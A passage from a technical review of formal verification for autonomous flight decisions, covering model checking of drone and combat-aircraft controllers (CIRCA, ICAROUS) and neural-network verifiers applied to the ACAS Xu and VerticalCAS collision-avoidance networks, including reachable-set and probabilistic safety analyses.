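Humphrey and Muñoz noticed each of these faults in the printed output of simulation runs, and SPIN then confirmed the violation with a counterexample, so finding the faults did not require exhaustive search. Their model has few branches, since only the number of steps to each waypoint and to landing can vary. After the repairs, SPIN proved the properties that had failed, which simulation could not have done.

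Even this small model led to state explosion. SPIN proved that the aircraft reaches the last two waypoints in the right order, but could not finish the check for all the waypoints, even with much more memory. Checking time can grow exponentially with the number of temporal operators in the specification.

The repaired code passed 43 of the 44 tests that the ICAROUS developers run. The failed test involves the module that monitors for conflicts with other aircraft, which the SPIN model left out. Humphrey and Muñoz plan to add this module, but their proofs do not yet cover the interaction that matters most for evasion.

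A hand-written model can also differ from the code it represents, and automatic translation reduces that risk. Miller, Whalen and Cofer describe a translator that converts designs in popular commercial modelling languages into the input of several model checkers, and they present three industrial case studies. Researchers have translated agents written in Soar, an architecture based on if-then rules, for the symbolic checker nuXmv and for UPPAAL, which handles real-time limits. An error in the translator could still make the model differ from the code, but engineers can test one translator more thoroughly than a new hand-written model for each design.

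### Every arrangement of obstacles within limits

Checking one flight plan does not show what would happen if the obstacles were somewhere else. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues model a single drone with a fixed mission policy. The drone moves step by step through a bounded three-dimensional space while its battery runs down. The positions of obstacles and no-fly zones and the altitude limits are unknowns in the formula, and the SMT solver chooses their values within stated bounds.

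The solver looks for an arrangement and a flight that together violate the mission requirements, for example by putting the drone in an emergency state from which it can no longer recover safely. If it finds such a pair, the engineer gets the map and the route that fails on it. If no such pair exists, the policy is safe for every arrangement within the bounds.

Ul Ain and colleagues present this as a step from checking one system to checking a whole family of systems. The idea is familiar from model checking, where values that the solver chooses at the start and then keeps fixed are part of the initial state. Their contribution is to apply it systematically to the map of a drone mission. The proof still covers only the permitted number of obstacles and a limited number of steps.

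In combat, the method would suit missile sites whose range the planner treats as a no-fly zone. One query could cover every placement of, say, three sites. A missile in flight is harder to model because it responds to the aircraft's moves. The solver would have to choose a new missile movement at each step, within the missile's speed and turning limits, so the number of unknowns would grow with the length of the engagement.

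### CIRCA: controllers for aircraft under missile attack

The closest early precedent for a model-checked evasion decision is CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture. David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin created it at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s. Researchers at Honeywell, and later at the company SIFT, extended it with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. CIRCA calls a model checker after each decision it makes while building a controller, rather than checking a finished one.

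Goldman, Musliner and Pelican use an uncrewed combat aircraft as an example in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers*. The aircraft must release chaff and begin evasive manoeuvres when enemy radar targets it. To do this in time, the controller must check for threats often enough and respond within a fixed limit.

*Building Coordinated Real-Time Control Plans*, by Musliner, Pelican and Krebsbach (2002), calculates how often a satellite's controller must check for events. An event may disappear after 500 milliseconds, and the camera needs up to 300 milliseconds to record it, so the controller must check at least every 200 milliseconds.

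When the controller takes several actions in a row, the time left for each depends on how long the earlier ones took. Suppose a missile takes at least 10 seconds to reach the aircraft. The controller needs up to 2 seconds to notice the launch, 3 to release chaff and 4 to complete a turn, for a total of up to 9 seconds, so the aircraft escapes. If the designer adds a 2-second radio message before the turn, the total can reach 11 seconds and the missile may arrive first. Each action still takes well under 10 seconds, so a check that restarted the clock in every state would miss the fault.

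CIRCA therefore translates the controller into a timed automaton, a model with a finite number of states and clocks that measure how long each process has been running. It assumes the worst throughout: its own actions take as long as they can, and threats strike as early as they can. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a reachable state that has no action yet, and choose an action for it.
2. Ask the model checker whether the controller so far can reach failure.
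3. If it can, use the counterexample to change an earlier choice. Otherwise, update the list of reachable states and continue.

During this process, the checker treats states without an action as safe, so a "safe" result is a proof only at the last check, when every reachable state has an action.

The counterexamples greatly shorten the planner's search. A simple planner undoes its latest choice after each failure, even if that choice played no part in the failure. In *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces*, Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2004) instead had the planner return to the latest choice that appeared in the counterexample. On a robot-arm problem, the simple method backtracked 235 times and still had no solution after 20 minutes, while the new method backtracked 93 times and finished in 4.9 seconds.

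Repeated threats caused a different difficulty. *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans*, by Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2011), describes it for a vehicle that makes quick corrections during a long journey. The checker explores a correction early in the journey, then slightly later, and so on, treating each timing as a new state. An aircraft that dodges several missiles on the way to a target produces the same pattern. By recognising such loops and compressing them into a few states, the group reduced some checks from hours to less than a second.

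Researchers also ran CIRCA's missile problems in simulation. Musliner and Krebsbach's *Multi-Agent Mission Coordination via Negotiation* describes five uncrewed F-16-type aircraft sent to destroy a ground target. The aircraft divided the expected threats among themselves, and CIRCA built controllers to handle them. Near the target, the lead aircraft took the group through evasive manoeuvres that defeated a radar-guided missile, and another aircraft released flares against a heat-seeking one.

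On the way in, the group passed a radar-guided missile site that the researchers had deliberately left out of the agents' information. None of the controllers checked for that threat, so one aircraft made no attempt to evade, and a missile destroyed it. Within three seconds, the remaining aircraft had divided its duties among themselves and built new controllers.

A known threat can be just as dangerous if the controller for it is not ready. In *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments*, Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach (2003) flew three simulated aircraft through the same mission. The aircraft took off almost at once and built most of their controllers in flight, without enough time to cover every threat and goal. They differed only in how they chose what to work on next:

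- The aircraft that preferred the quickest planning problems survived two missile attacks but had no plan for destroying its targets when it reached them.
- Another always chose the plan with the highest expected value. It worked on a valuable target in a later phase, neglected a missile threat in the current one, and was shot down.
- The third gave less weight to distant rewards. It survived and destroyed both targets.

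Neither loss contradicts the model checker, because the controller in use at the time did not include the threat that destroyed the aircraft. CIRCA's proofs also assume the effect of each action. The model specifies what an action changes and how long it takes, so it can show that the aircraft begins to evade in time. It contains no geometry, so it cannot show that the turn makes the missile miss or that it does not lead the aircraft into another missile.

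When no controller can handle every threat, the original CIRCA fails to produce a plan, according to *HyCIRCA*, an Air Force report by Goldman, Bryce and colleagues (2018). In one aircraft problem, the landing gear could break, with no way to repair it or land safely without it. CIRCA quickly found a safe plan, which was to stay on the runway. A later version weighs the probability of failure against the value of the mission, so it can accept some risk for a useful flight.

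HyCIRCA also added a solver for continuous, non-linear motion. Goldman and colleagues had planned to call it after each decision, as they did with the timed checker, but it was too slow, so they used it only to check controllers that had already passed the timed analysis.

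## Learned networks: proving properties of a neural decision component

A neural network's weights and constants are fixed once training ends, so the trained network is a formula, although it has no if-then rules for an engineer to translate. In the most common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant to get a sum *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*). This unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), is active when *z* is positive and inactive otherwise.

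If an engineer fixes which units are active, every "max" disappears and each output becomes a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The network thus divides its inputs into regions with one linear formula each, much as a fuzzy system divides them into cells. Each formula is easier to check than a fuzzy system's because it contains no products of inputs, but the number of formulas makes verification difficult, since 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. The borders between regions also depend on all the network's weights, whereas the borders of fuzzy cells lie at known peaks.

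### Bounds and splits in a network of two units

A neural-network verifier avoids most of these combinations by working out how large or small each unit's output can be. Take a network with two inputs and two units:

*y* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*) + max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*).

The output *y* is the absolute difference between the two inputs. If the inputs were compass directions between 0 and 180 degrees, scaled from 0 to 1, *y* would be the angle between them on the same scale. The property *y* ≥ 0.2 would then require the directions to differ by at least 36 degrees, much like the heading rule.

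Let *x₂* lie between 0 and 0.4. The verifier carries the input ranges through the network one step at a time:

| Quantity | Range if *x₁* is 0.6 to 1 | Range if *x₁* is 0.3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁* − *x₂* | 0.2 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 |
| Output of first unit | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| *x₂* − *x₁* | −1 to −0.2 | −1 to 0.1 |
| Output of second unit | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| *y* | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 1.1 |

The bounds alone prove the property when *x₁* is between 0.6 and 1. They are inconclusive for the wider range, because *y* may never fall as low as its lower bound of 0.

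The verifier then splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is active, *x₁* is larger than *x₂*, the second unit outputs 0, and *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*. Values such as *x₁* = 0.36 and *x₂* = 0.35 violate the property. So does *x₁* = *x₂* = 0.35, at the border between the two cases, where *y* = 0. Running the network on this input confirms the counterexample.

Splitting can also produce a proof. Suppose the property is *y* ≤ 1, with *x₁* again between 0.3 and 1. The upper bound in the table is 1.1 because it sums the largest outputs of two units that cannot both be large at once. When the first unit is active, *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*, which is at most 1. When it is inactive, *y* = *x₂* − *x₁*, which is at most 0.1, so the property holds in both cases.

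Newer verifiers often need fewer splits because they bound each unit's output with a linear formula instead of a number. The difference *z* = *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −0.1 and 1. Over that range, the first unit's output is at most (*z* + 0.1)/1.1 and the second's is at most 0.1(1 − *z*)/1.1. The sum of these bounds is (0.9*z* + 0.2)/1.1, which is at most 1, so the verifier proves *y* ≤ 1 without splitting.

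A verifier can also split the input ranges. For *x₁* between 0.65 and 1, simple bounds prove that *y* is at least 0.25, so only the values from 0.3 to 0.65 need more work. Splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving every range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs but 4,096 for the twelve inputs in the evasion study by Niu and colleagues.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a solver of this kind to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which uses turns to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some certified avionics. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

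Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right, where a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

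Katz and colleagues tested general-purpose solvers on these networks with eight simple queries, allowing four hours for each. Z3, which had checked the fuzzy pendulum controller, answered none. Two other SMT solvers answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each unit by two variables, one for the sum before the "max" and one for the output, and temporarily lets their values violate the "max" relation. It corrects the violations one at a time and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to make splitting on the rest unnecessary. The work still grows exponentially in the worst case, and they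 proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

They then checked ten properties. Computing times are totals over the networks that gave an answer:

| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23 |
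| φ3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| φ4 | Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 |
| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer on 1 | – |
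| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated on 1 | 11 |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right turn: strong left turn | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 |

The developers treated the two violated properties differently. The counterexample to φ8 confirmed a mismatch with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. They judged the violations of φ2 acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away, and φ2 was stricter than necessary in ruling this out.

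A proved property can also be weaker than it sounds. In φ3 the intruder is about 460 to 550 metres ahead, and the aircraft approach each other at more than 590 metres per second, so they meet within a second. In that time a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. A network that violated φ3 would have a gross fault, but satisfying it at that distance could hardly prevent a collision. φ3 also does not specify the direction of the turn.

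### Where the tools stood in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on common problems since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part that year. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took about five minutes in total, while Reluplex had needed about ten days of computing for the queries it could answer, but PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

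The published results list the queries only by number, but their order and the pattern of answers match the ten properties. If the queries are those properties, φ1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex gave no answer. φ7 is false: in 0.37 seconds, α,β-CROWN found an input for which the network orders a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. φ2 holds on two of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, whereas they had reported that it held on only one. Rounding in Reluplex may explain the difference.

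Another set of 50 queries, labelled "monotonic", also used the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe the exact properties. Monotonicity normally means that increasing one input can move an output in only one direction. The proposed check that ALPHA's defensiveness score never falls when a threat comes closer is an example. Such a query needs two copies of the same network, which the competition's new specification language allows.

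The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about the classifier, but each covers only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas φ7 covers every distance and direction in the network's range. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 image-classifier queries chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each.

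The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer queries. The organisers can normally catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are correct. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer and NeuralSAT gave 94, while PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second overall.

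These tools mostly check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and describe it as the most mature approach. In their example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated error.

The ACAS Xu study included checks of this kind, which show how quickly proof time can rise as the allowed error grows. Around one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in the inputs do not alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Around another input, it proved that changes of up to 0.025 do not alter the advisory, but found a change of at most 0.05 that does.

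For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues describe methods that bound the probability of an unsafe action instead of ruling it out. In combat that is a weaker assurance because, as with random testing, an enemy can look for the rare unsafe cases. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors accumulate.

### Safe regions for climbing and descending

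Working out beforehand which commands leave the aircraft a way to escape can make a single-step check more informative. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that issues climb and descent commands and is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X for airliners. VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLUs. Their four inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rates of both aircraft, and the time until they lose horizontal separation.

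The study counts it as a near collision if the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose the aircraft is flying level, the intruder is holding the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, so it reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on its height gain after *t* seconds is

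25*t* − 25²/(2 × 8.04) = 25*t* − 39 feet.

The aircraft gains 86 feet in 5 seconds, which is too little, and 211 feet in 10 seconds, which is enough. The advisory is safe if at least 5.6 seconds remain.

This is stricter than necessary, because the system issues a new advisory every second and can strengthen or reverse the old one. Julian and colleagues call an advisory "safeable" if some later advisory can still prevent a near collision. They require that a network never issue an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists, a rule with the same form as the conditional heading rule. If every advisory is safeable, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never gets too close. Checking single advisories therefore supports a property of the whole path, as long as the aircraft move as the formulas assume.

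Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers replaced the curved borders of the regions with line segments. They divided the climb rates into 100 ranges and the time into narrow slices, which produced 42,032 queries. These took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network output "clear of conflict" when it should have ordered a manoeuvre.

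The line segments had slightly enlarged the regions to check, which could have created false counterexamples. To test this, the researchers repeated the checks for one network with enlarged and with reduced regions, each at five levels of detail. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time, so the approximation had not caused them.

Some counterexamples expose real faults, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when a collision is imminent. Others result from a requirement that no trained network is likely to meet. At certain points, the region where it is too late to climb touches the region where it is too late to descend. The network has to switch advisories exactly there, but a network that approximates a table will always switch in slightly the wrong place. Julian and colleagues propose applying the requirement only where at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network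 some room to switch.

The regions also assume that the pilot complies at once, and the time input has a fixed meaning only while the closing speed stays constant. A missile that steers towards the aircraft would require different regions, based on how hard the missile can turn.

### Fuzzy trees and neural networks compared

Nick Ernest, who developed the method behind ALPHA, has said that genetic fuzzy trees "can be formally verified and validated or certified; whereas other methods cannot". The statement appears in Thales' *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making* (2022), a promotional article that gives no evidence for it. The claim about other methods was already false, because Reluplex had proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks five years earlier.

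A weaker version has some support. In 2017 a designer with an ordinary SMT solver could check a small fuzzy system but not an ACAS Xu network. Even so, Z3 never finished on the four-input fuzzy model of Ren and colleagues, so fuzzy rules do not guarantee an easy proof either. None of these studies trained both kinds of controller for the same task, which makes any comparison rough:

| | Fuzzy tree for StarCraft II | One ACAS Xu network |
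|---|---|---|
| Size | 150 rules | 300 units, about 13,000 parameters |
| Inputs | 10 | 5 |
| Formula in each region | Polynomial | Linear |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, rule by rule | No |
| Repair after a counterexample | Edit rules by hand | Retrain |

Verifiers have handled much larger neural networks than fuzzy trees, partly because linear formulas are easier to solve and partly because an annual competition has led developers to improve the tools. Some of those networks also have far more inputs than ALPHA. The image classifier with 138 million parameters has about 150,000, but the proofs about it cover only small changes to one image. A large number of inputs makes verification harder when a property covers wide ranges of all of them. A tree has an advantage when a property concerns only one branch, such as ALPHA's defensiveness score, because a solver can ignore the other inputs,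 whereas every output of a fully connected network depends on every input.

Readable rules matter most after a check has failed. In the StarCraft II tree, the designers fixed the healing violation by changing one rule. The counterexample to φ8 showed the developers of ACAS Xu an input that produced a wrong advisory, but no single coefficient to correct. They can add such inputs to the training data, but retraining may change every weight, so the earlier proofs no longer apply and the properties must be checked again. Rechecking would have taken days of computing in 2017, but now takes minutes for a network of this size. The fuzzy tree has therefore lost much of its advantage in rechecking, though it still makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

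### Checking a network that evades missiles

ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS are designed to avoid civil traffic, so the results for them do not show whether anyone has verified a network trained for air combat or missile evasion. The same verification tools could check such a network against the heading rule.

Suppose a network receives the distance and bearing of two missiles, along with the aircraft's own speed and altitude, and scores eight headings. For each heading and each missile, the verifier looks for an input with these features:

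- The missile is within 20 km.
- Its bearing is less than 45 degrees from the heading.
- The network gives that heading the best score.

All three are linear constraints, and checking eight headings against two missiles takes 16 queries. Each query for north has two parts because bearings jump from 360 to 0 there. If no query has a solution, the network never turns into either missile, as the input-output rule defines it. A trained network could plausibly pass because two missiles always leave at least four headings open, so unlike the VerticalCAS networks, it would not have to switch outputs at an exact point.

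The policies of Niu and colleagues would be harder to check because they have more inputs and a fixed rule switches among three networks. But the verifier can add the rule's conditions to the query and check each network only where the aircraft would use it. If a network commands a bank angle or a turn rate instead of a heading, however, one command does not determine where the aircraft will point, so the heading rule becomes a path property.

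## Closed loop: from a correct command to a safe flight path

Each command changes the aircraft's position and heading, which become part of the input for the next command. The decision component, the aircraft and the threats therefore form a closed loop. As the hovering drone example showed, an aircraft can obey the heading rule with every command and still get too close to a threat. This can also happen when the aircraft cannot complete a turn before the next command arrives.

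### Turning both ways and flying straight on

The heading-selection component chooses whichever of eight headings points farthest from every threat. With one drone hovering 8 km north of the aircraft and another 10 km south, headings 90 and 270 are equally good. If the designer forgot to add a fixed rule for breaking ties, small errors in the measured bearings decide between them.

The aircraft flies at 300 metres per second and receives a command every two seconds. In that time it covers 600 metres but can turn only 20 degrees, and even that takes more than 5 g. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it turns instantly and then flies straight until the next command. It starts on heading 350, which is 10 degrees left of north. The first command is heading 90, so it turns right to heading 10. The second is heading 270, so it turns left, back to heading 350.

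If the commands keep alternating, the aircraft weaves 104 metres from side to side and gets 591 metres closer to the northern drone with every step. After 12 steps, or 24 seconds, it is 909 metres from that drone. Yet every command points at least 86 degrees away from both drones, and the rule requires only 45. Bearing errors of less than 5 degrees can produce the whole sequence. If ties were broken at random, exact alternation over 12 steps would happen about once in 4,000 encounters, but a proof has to cover that case.

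An aircraft that kept turning right would be flying due east after five steps and would never come within 6 km of either drone. The designer can therefore repair the component by letting it reverse a turn only when the opposite heading is better by more than the bearing errors could explain. The component must then store its current turn direction.

### Reachable sets and invariants

A reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach. The checker builds it one step at a time, as in the earlier searches. Because positions are continuous, the checker usually divides space into cells and records which ones the aircraft could be in.

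Suppose the component always completes a right turn, and the northern drone is 4.5 km ahead of an aircraft on heading 350. Over four steps the aircraft flies 591, 520, 386 and 205 metres further north. It then heads east, with a northward gap of 2.8 km to the drone. A checker with cells 1 km wide records only that the gap starts between 4 and 5 km. After one step the gap is between 3.4 and 4.4 km, which overlaps two cells, so the checker keeps the full range of both, from 3 to 5 km. Each step can lower the smallest possible gap by a full kilometre, so after four steps the set of possible gaps extends down to zero.

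Such a set is an overapproximation, meaning that it contains every state the aircraft can reach and some that it cannot. As with any abstraction, a proof still holds, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. The collision here is one, since with cells 100 metres wide the checker finds that the gap never falls below 2.6 km.

The checker can also work backwards from the collision, counting any gap under 1,000 metres as a failure. If the commands alternate, gaps under 1,591 metres lead to failure within one step, gaps under 2,182 metres within two, and gaps under 8,091 metres within 12. The starting gap of 8,000 metres falls in this last range, which reproduces the counterexample.

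For the steady right turn, working backwards gives the smallest gap from which the aircraft can still complete the turn:

| Current heading | Distance still to fly north | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1,701 m | 2,701 m |
| 10 | 1,111 m | 2,111 m |
| 30 | 591 m | 1,591 m |
| 50 | 205 m | 1,205 m |
| 70 or 90 | 0 m | 1,000 m |

The table defines an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here, the gap must be at least the value in the last column for the current heading. An aircraft on heading 10 with a gap of 2,111 metres turns to heading 30 and flies 520 metres north, which leaves 1,591 metres, exactly the value for heading 30. The other rows work out in the same way. The gap therefore never falls below 1,000 metres, however long the flight lasts, and there is no need to list the states along the way. A reversal breaks the invariant. If an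 aircraft on heading 10 with a gap of 2,111 metres turns left, one step later it is on heading 350 with a gap of 1,520 metres, less than the 2,701 metres required for that heading.

### The same fault in collision-avoidance networks

Published studies have encountered these reversals. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) computes forward reachable sets for VerticalCAS, the simplified climb-and-descent system, and for HorizontalCAS, a similar system that issues turns. The VerticalCAS analysis used 653,600 cells. A neural-network verifier determined which advisories the networks could give in each cell, which took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of computing.

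The researchers started with every state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At the end of those 40 seconds, all the reachable states had at least 390 feet of vertical separation. After another 29 seconds the set of reachable states stopped changing, which makes it an invariant and extends the proof to unlimited time. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once. It still held when the researchers widened the range of the pilot's vertical acceleration by 5 feet per second squared on either side, but when they widened it by 6, the set included a near collision, which may have been a false alarm.

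When the pilot could react up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable. The system orders a descent because the intruder is slightly above, but the pilot is still following an earlier order to climb. The aircraft passes through the intruder's altitude, and the system reverses its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by forbidding a second reversal.

Analyzing HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of computing, even with the aircraft speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof held with perfect sensors but failed with position errors of up to 5%. With those errors, the networks could issue either a strong left or a strong right turn advisory in many cells, regardless of the previous advisory. The analysis therefore could not rule out that the networks would alternate between the two until the aircraft nearly collided.

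### ACAS X for airliners

The airliner version of ACAS X picks its climb and descent advisories from a table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked a development version of this table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). Their model assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the aircraft with ACAS X changes only its vertical motion. Its pilot starts to follow an ordinary advisory within five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of *g* or more.

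For each advisory, they derived a safe region like those in the VerticalCAS study, which contains the encounters where following the advisory prevents a near collision. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs, however many advisories the system issues, as long as it issues only those whose safe region contains the current encounter. The formulas represent delay and acceleration as symbols rather than fixed numbers, so the proof also covers other values and later versions of the table.

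The researchers then compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points, about 15.2 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory could not be proved safe but another advisory could. The remaining 97.7% are not all safe points, because they include those where no advisory could be proved safe, which Jeannin and colleagues do not count separately.

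In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate and will arrive in about 22 seconds. Without an advisory, the aircraft would be 1,000 feet above the intruder by then. The table gives the advisory "do not climb". The aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. The main cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve.

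Many of the 15.2 billion cases may be harmless, because the model ignores ACAS X's later corrections. The comparison could also miss unsafe cases. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates the scores and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight when the ground is close or there are several intruders.

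### Early ACAS Xu networks collide

The ten properties in the Reluplex study constrain only single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the same networks keep two aircraft apart.

The analysis assumes conditions that favor the system: sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. It checks for a collision once per second, when the system issues its advisories.

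Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 small sets of states. For each set, they undid one second of flight under each possible advisory and kept only the earlier states in which the network would have given that advisory. They repeated this until either no earlier states were left or the aircraft were beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. In the second case, they had found a complete path to a near collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, which made the search finite and let them run the network on each rounded input instead of analysing its units.

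The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. The original networks also failed when the researchers replayed the encounters on them, so rounding did not cause the failures. In one case, a fast intruder is approaching from behind and the aircraft is already moving clear of its path, but the system orders a turn that takes the aircraft back in front of the intruder. In another, the system orders a turn at the edge of its range, and the aircraft is too slow to get away.

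In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely cause. An input-output check that treats each side of the jump separately could easily miss what happens when a flight crosses it.

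They did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the system with rounded inputs. They found another near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. In 150 million simulated random encounters at equal altitude, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second had a near collision, but the backward search found one at 882.

These networks were early prototypes, so the result does not show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe. One later design combines a network with a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a verifier that divides the inputs into boxes and checks whether the network's advisories agree with the original lookup table in each box. Agreement with a table is again an input-output property, so it ensures a safe flight path only if the table's own advisories do.

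### A bound of 0.0605 on near collisions

A reachable set includes every state the aircraft could reach, however unlikely. If the pilot may react badly and the intruder may accelerate at random, some unlikely sequence of events nearly always ends in a near collision, and the proof fails. Katz, Julian and colleagues therefore bounded the probability of a near collision for the VerticalCAS networks in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021).

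For a given state *s* and advisory *a*, the probability of an eventual near collision is

*P*(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *P*(*s′*),

where *T* is the chance that *s′* comes next and the sum runs over all possible next states. Near collisions themselves have probability 1, and the computation works backwards from them. Because each cell covers many states, the method assumes the worst advisory that the network could give anywhere in the cell, followed by the worst cell the aircraft could then enter. The result can be too high but never too low.

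In a simplified test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first version of the method gave an upper bound of 1 on the probability of a near collision, which is true of any probability. Splitting the cells that most affected the bound lowered it to 0.0268. The full analysis, which took about ten days on nine processor cores, showed that the probability of a near collision is less than 0.0605, or about 1 in 17, from any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. In the worst state, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet lower. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

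These figures assume that, every second, the intruder accelerates upwards at an eighth of *g*, downwards at an eighth of *g*, or not at all, each with probability one third. They also assume that the pilot responds one second late and, while an advisory to climb or descend is in force, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The assumptions about the pilot are pessimistic, and the bound is too high for ordinary traffic if real pilots do better.

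The model of the intruder is far too optimistic for a missile. Over 40 seconds, any particular sequence of intruder accelerations has a probability of 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 12 billion billion, so even a sequence that always defeats the networks hardly affects the bound. A missile's guidance is designed to find such a sequence. To cover missiles, the computation would have to use the worst case over the intruder's accelerations instead of the average.

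### Proofs against an intruder that manoeuvres

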